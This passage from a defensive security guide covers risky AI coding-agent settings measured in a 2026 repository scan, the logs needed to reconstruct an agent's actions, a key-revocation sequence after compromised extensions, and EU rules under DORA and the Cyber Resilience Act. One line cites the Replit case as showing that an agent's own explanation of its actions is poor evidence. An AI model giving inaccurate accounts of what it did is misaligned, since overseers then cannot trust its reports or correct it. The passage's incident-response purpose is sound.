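An agent's settings can also undermine careful updating, for example by making it fetch whatever version of an MCP server is newest. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) measured how common such settings are. They started with 9,295 public GitHub repositories and removed duplicates and those with few agent files, which left 2,660 "setups" that combine at least two kinds of agent component, and 511 collections of skills. They analysed scans dated 6 September 2026.

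| Setting | Share of the 2,660 setups |
|---|---|
| An MCP server package without a fixed version | 9.8% |
| A skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 3.8% |
| A standing permission to run a broad class of commands | 2.5% |
| At least one of these | 15.4% |

Many setups had no MCP servers. Of the 1,063 that had them, 24.5% had a package without a fixed version. Fixing a package's version makes the choice of version explicit, but its dependencies can still change unless the developer fixes their versions too.

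To check the scanner's results, Kapner and colleagues used a second program to repeat the tests on the same versions of the files. Claude Fable 5.1 then judged 158 cases in which the programs disagreed or the meaning depended on context, such as a setting in an example file. Finally, one of the researchers reviewed 743 cases by hand and agreed with the recorded result in 93.3% of them.

Agreement was only 70.7% for the cases that Claude had decided, with a kappa score of 0.23, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This weak agreement hardly affects the totals. The share of setups with a problem, including some formatting errors, is 17.9%. It would be 17.8% if the researchers had rejected every disputed case and 18.3% if they had accepted them all.

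Both programs made the more instructive mistake of treating broad permission to use a file-search command as permission to run anything, because that command can start other programs. According to Claude Code's documentation, such a permission does not cover this use, so Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings. The same team had written both programs and made the same wrong assumption in each.

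The 15.4% is the share of setups with something to review. The study did not run any of the agents, so it does not show how many of these setups an attacker could exploit, and a sandbox or company policy may limit what a broad permission allows. It also did not measure how many risky settings the scanner missed. Private company repositories may differ from public ones whose owners advertise their agent tools. Still, a company can easily run the same checks on its own repositories, since each check reads only one file at a time.

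### Records needed to reconstruct an agent's action

After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent did and why. The agent's own explanation is poor evidence, as the Replit case showed. Investigators can reconstruct what happened from six records taken together, but a SaaS customer can normally get only some of them without the vendor's help.

| Record | What it shows | What a SaaS customer can usually see |
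|---|---|---|
| User | Whose request or account started the action | The account, in the logs of the connected system |
| Tool version | Whether an altered or faulty release was running | Little, because the vendor updates its own servers |
| Source content | What the agent read before it acted | The original email or record, if it still exists, but perhaps not which parts the model received |
| Command | The exact action and its inputs | Requests that reached the customer's other systems |
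| Credential | Which key or token the agent used | The name of the connected app or token |
| Destination | Where the request or data went | Traffic to the customer's own systems, but not traffic leaving the vendor's |

This guide is general because logs differ between products and subscriptions. Drift's customers could reconstruct much of the theft from Salesforce's logs, but a theft through EchoLeak would have left Copilot's customers with far less evidence. Before signing, a buyer should therefore ask the vendor which of the six records it keeps, for how long, and how quickly it would hand them over.

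A company can collect all six for a coding agent that runs on its own machines. A program that the agent can't access should store them, because an agent with the user's full access could change or delete a log kept on the same laptop. The log should identify each key by name and leave out its value, because a log containing key values would be worth stealing.

Thoughtworks recommends combining logs from laptops, login systems, code repositories and cloud services. An unfamiliar process on a laptop may be harmless, but it needs urgent attention if an unusual login and bulk copying of repositories follow. A new SSH key, like the one the altered Claude Code extension planted, is also worth an alert. Someone has to be responsible for these alerts and know what developers normally do, since developers also add SSH keys for legitimate reasons.

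### A revocation sequence

When a coding agent or one of its extensions turns out to be compromised, the order of the response matters:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the network, but keep its files as evidence.
2. From a different, trusted computer, cancel every session, token and key that the machine could reach.
3. Try the old keys to confirm that each service now rejects them.
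4. Check the connected services for anything the attacker did or added, such as new users, keys, apps or pipeline jobs.
5. Rebuild the machine from a clean copy, and give it new keys with narrower access.

Disconnecting comes first partly because some malware reacts to revocation. According to a Security Boulevard headline, the TanStack attack "punishes you for revoking your token". An attacker who is still connected could also copy the new keys, as may have happened during Aqua's incomplete rotation.

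The test in the third step takes seconds and would have revealed the npm token that Cline left active after deleting the wrong one, but it only works for keys the company knows about. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an attack that used an overlooked key. Build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, ran the TanStack malware on 11 May. The company replaced the keys it believed the malware had exposed, but missed one. On 14 May, 60 hours after the infection, an attacker used that key to change code and then began copying the company's repositories.

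Grafana Labs learned of this on 16 May from a ransom demand. It refused to pay and suspended all its GitHub apps that evening, not only those it knew were affected. It took about 30 hours from confirming the break-in to replace or suspend every key the attacker might have reached. The company later audited 280 GitHub apps and scanned 1,200 repositories. Mandiant, which it hired for an independent check, found no evidence of tampering in the code delivered to users. A company that already has an up-to-date list of which tools hold which keys could do this work much faster.

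Revoking keys may not remove access that an attacker has already added. Knostic, a security company, reports malicious VS Code extensions that plant a backdoor in the developer's GitHub account. The backdoor remains after the developer uninstalls the extension, changes the password and revokes the token, so someone has to look for it in the account.

The last step, rebuilding the system, is the most disruptive, and companies may be tempted to skip it. After the October incident, Cursor told users to rebuild the whole system if its cleanup scripts failed or they could not confirm that the machine was safe, according to Mynavi News. Help Net Security reports that Phorion suggested checking the computer's SSH logs for logins with the attacker's key. Such a login would make a rebuild clearly necessary. The absence of one is weaker evidence that the machine is safe, because an intruder may have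 deleted the log entry.

With a SaaS vendor, the customer has no machine to disconnect, so it should revoke the vendor's access from its own side, for example in Salesforce or Google Workspace. It should reconnect only after the vendor has explained what happened. Salesloft asked Drift's customers to reconnect before it had given that explanation.

### DORA and suppliers to financial firms

Customers often depend on the supplier to tell them when something is wrong, and two EU laws now regulate parts of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It places most duties on these firms, which pass some on to suppliers by contract.

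As adopted in 2022, DORA requires a financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and to report major incidents to its regulator. Each contract must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects its service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also have the right to inspect and audit the supplier. European regulators directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical.

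These rules cover SaaS, so a bank can use them to demand logs and help from the maker of an AI assistant. They work less well when an employee connects a tool without the bank's knowledge, as happened at Vercel, because the bank has no contract with the supplier that could include these terms.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and its limits

The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, whatever industry their customers are in. Its reporting duties fall on these manufacturers and began on 11 September 2026, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that "all entities" must now report. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

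A manufacturer must report two kinds of event: a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, and a severe incident that affects the security of its product. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

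The reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The Act also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users but sets no deadline in hours, so users could hear later than the authorities.

The duty covers products already on the market, but the Amazon Q, Nx and Cline incidents happened before it began. The altered Claude Code extension appeared seven weeks after the duty began. Cursor probably had to report it, because Cursor's editor is software that users install and the Act counts an incident as severe if it leads to malicious code running on users' systems. Organisations that support open-source projects without selling them, which the Act calls stewards, have no reporting duty until December 2027.

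Most SaaS falls outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July, explains that the Act covers software only if the user receives it and runs it on their own side. Software that users only access remotely on the vendor's servers is generally a service, which the Act does not cover. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the Commission interprets the law.

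An exception covers remote processing that an installed product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed the processing or is responsible for it. Claude Code runs on the user's computer but cannot work without the model on Anthropic's servers, so those servers probably count as part of the product. It is less clear whether another company's model counts as part of an editor that relies on it. The guidance also excludes the manufacturer's own build pipeline and the systems that distribute its security updates, although a malicious release from them could still be a reportable incident.

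Drift and Agentforce run on their vendors' servers, so they would generally fall outside the Act. The Act would therefore probably not require a vendor to report a theft like the one from Drift, the longest exposure in the table. Other EU laws might still require a report, such as the data protection rules if the stolen records contained personal data.
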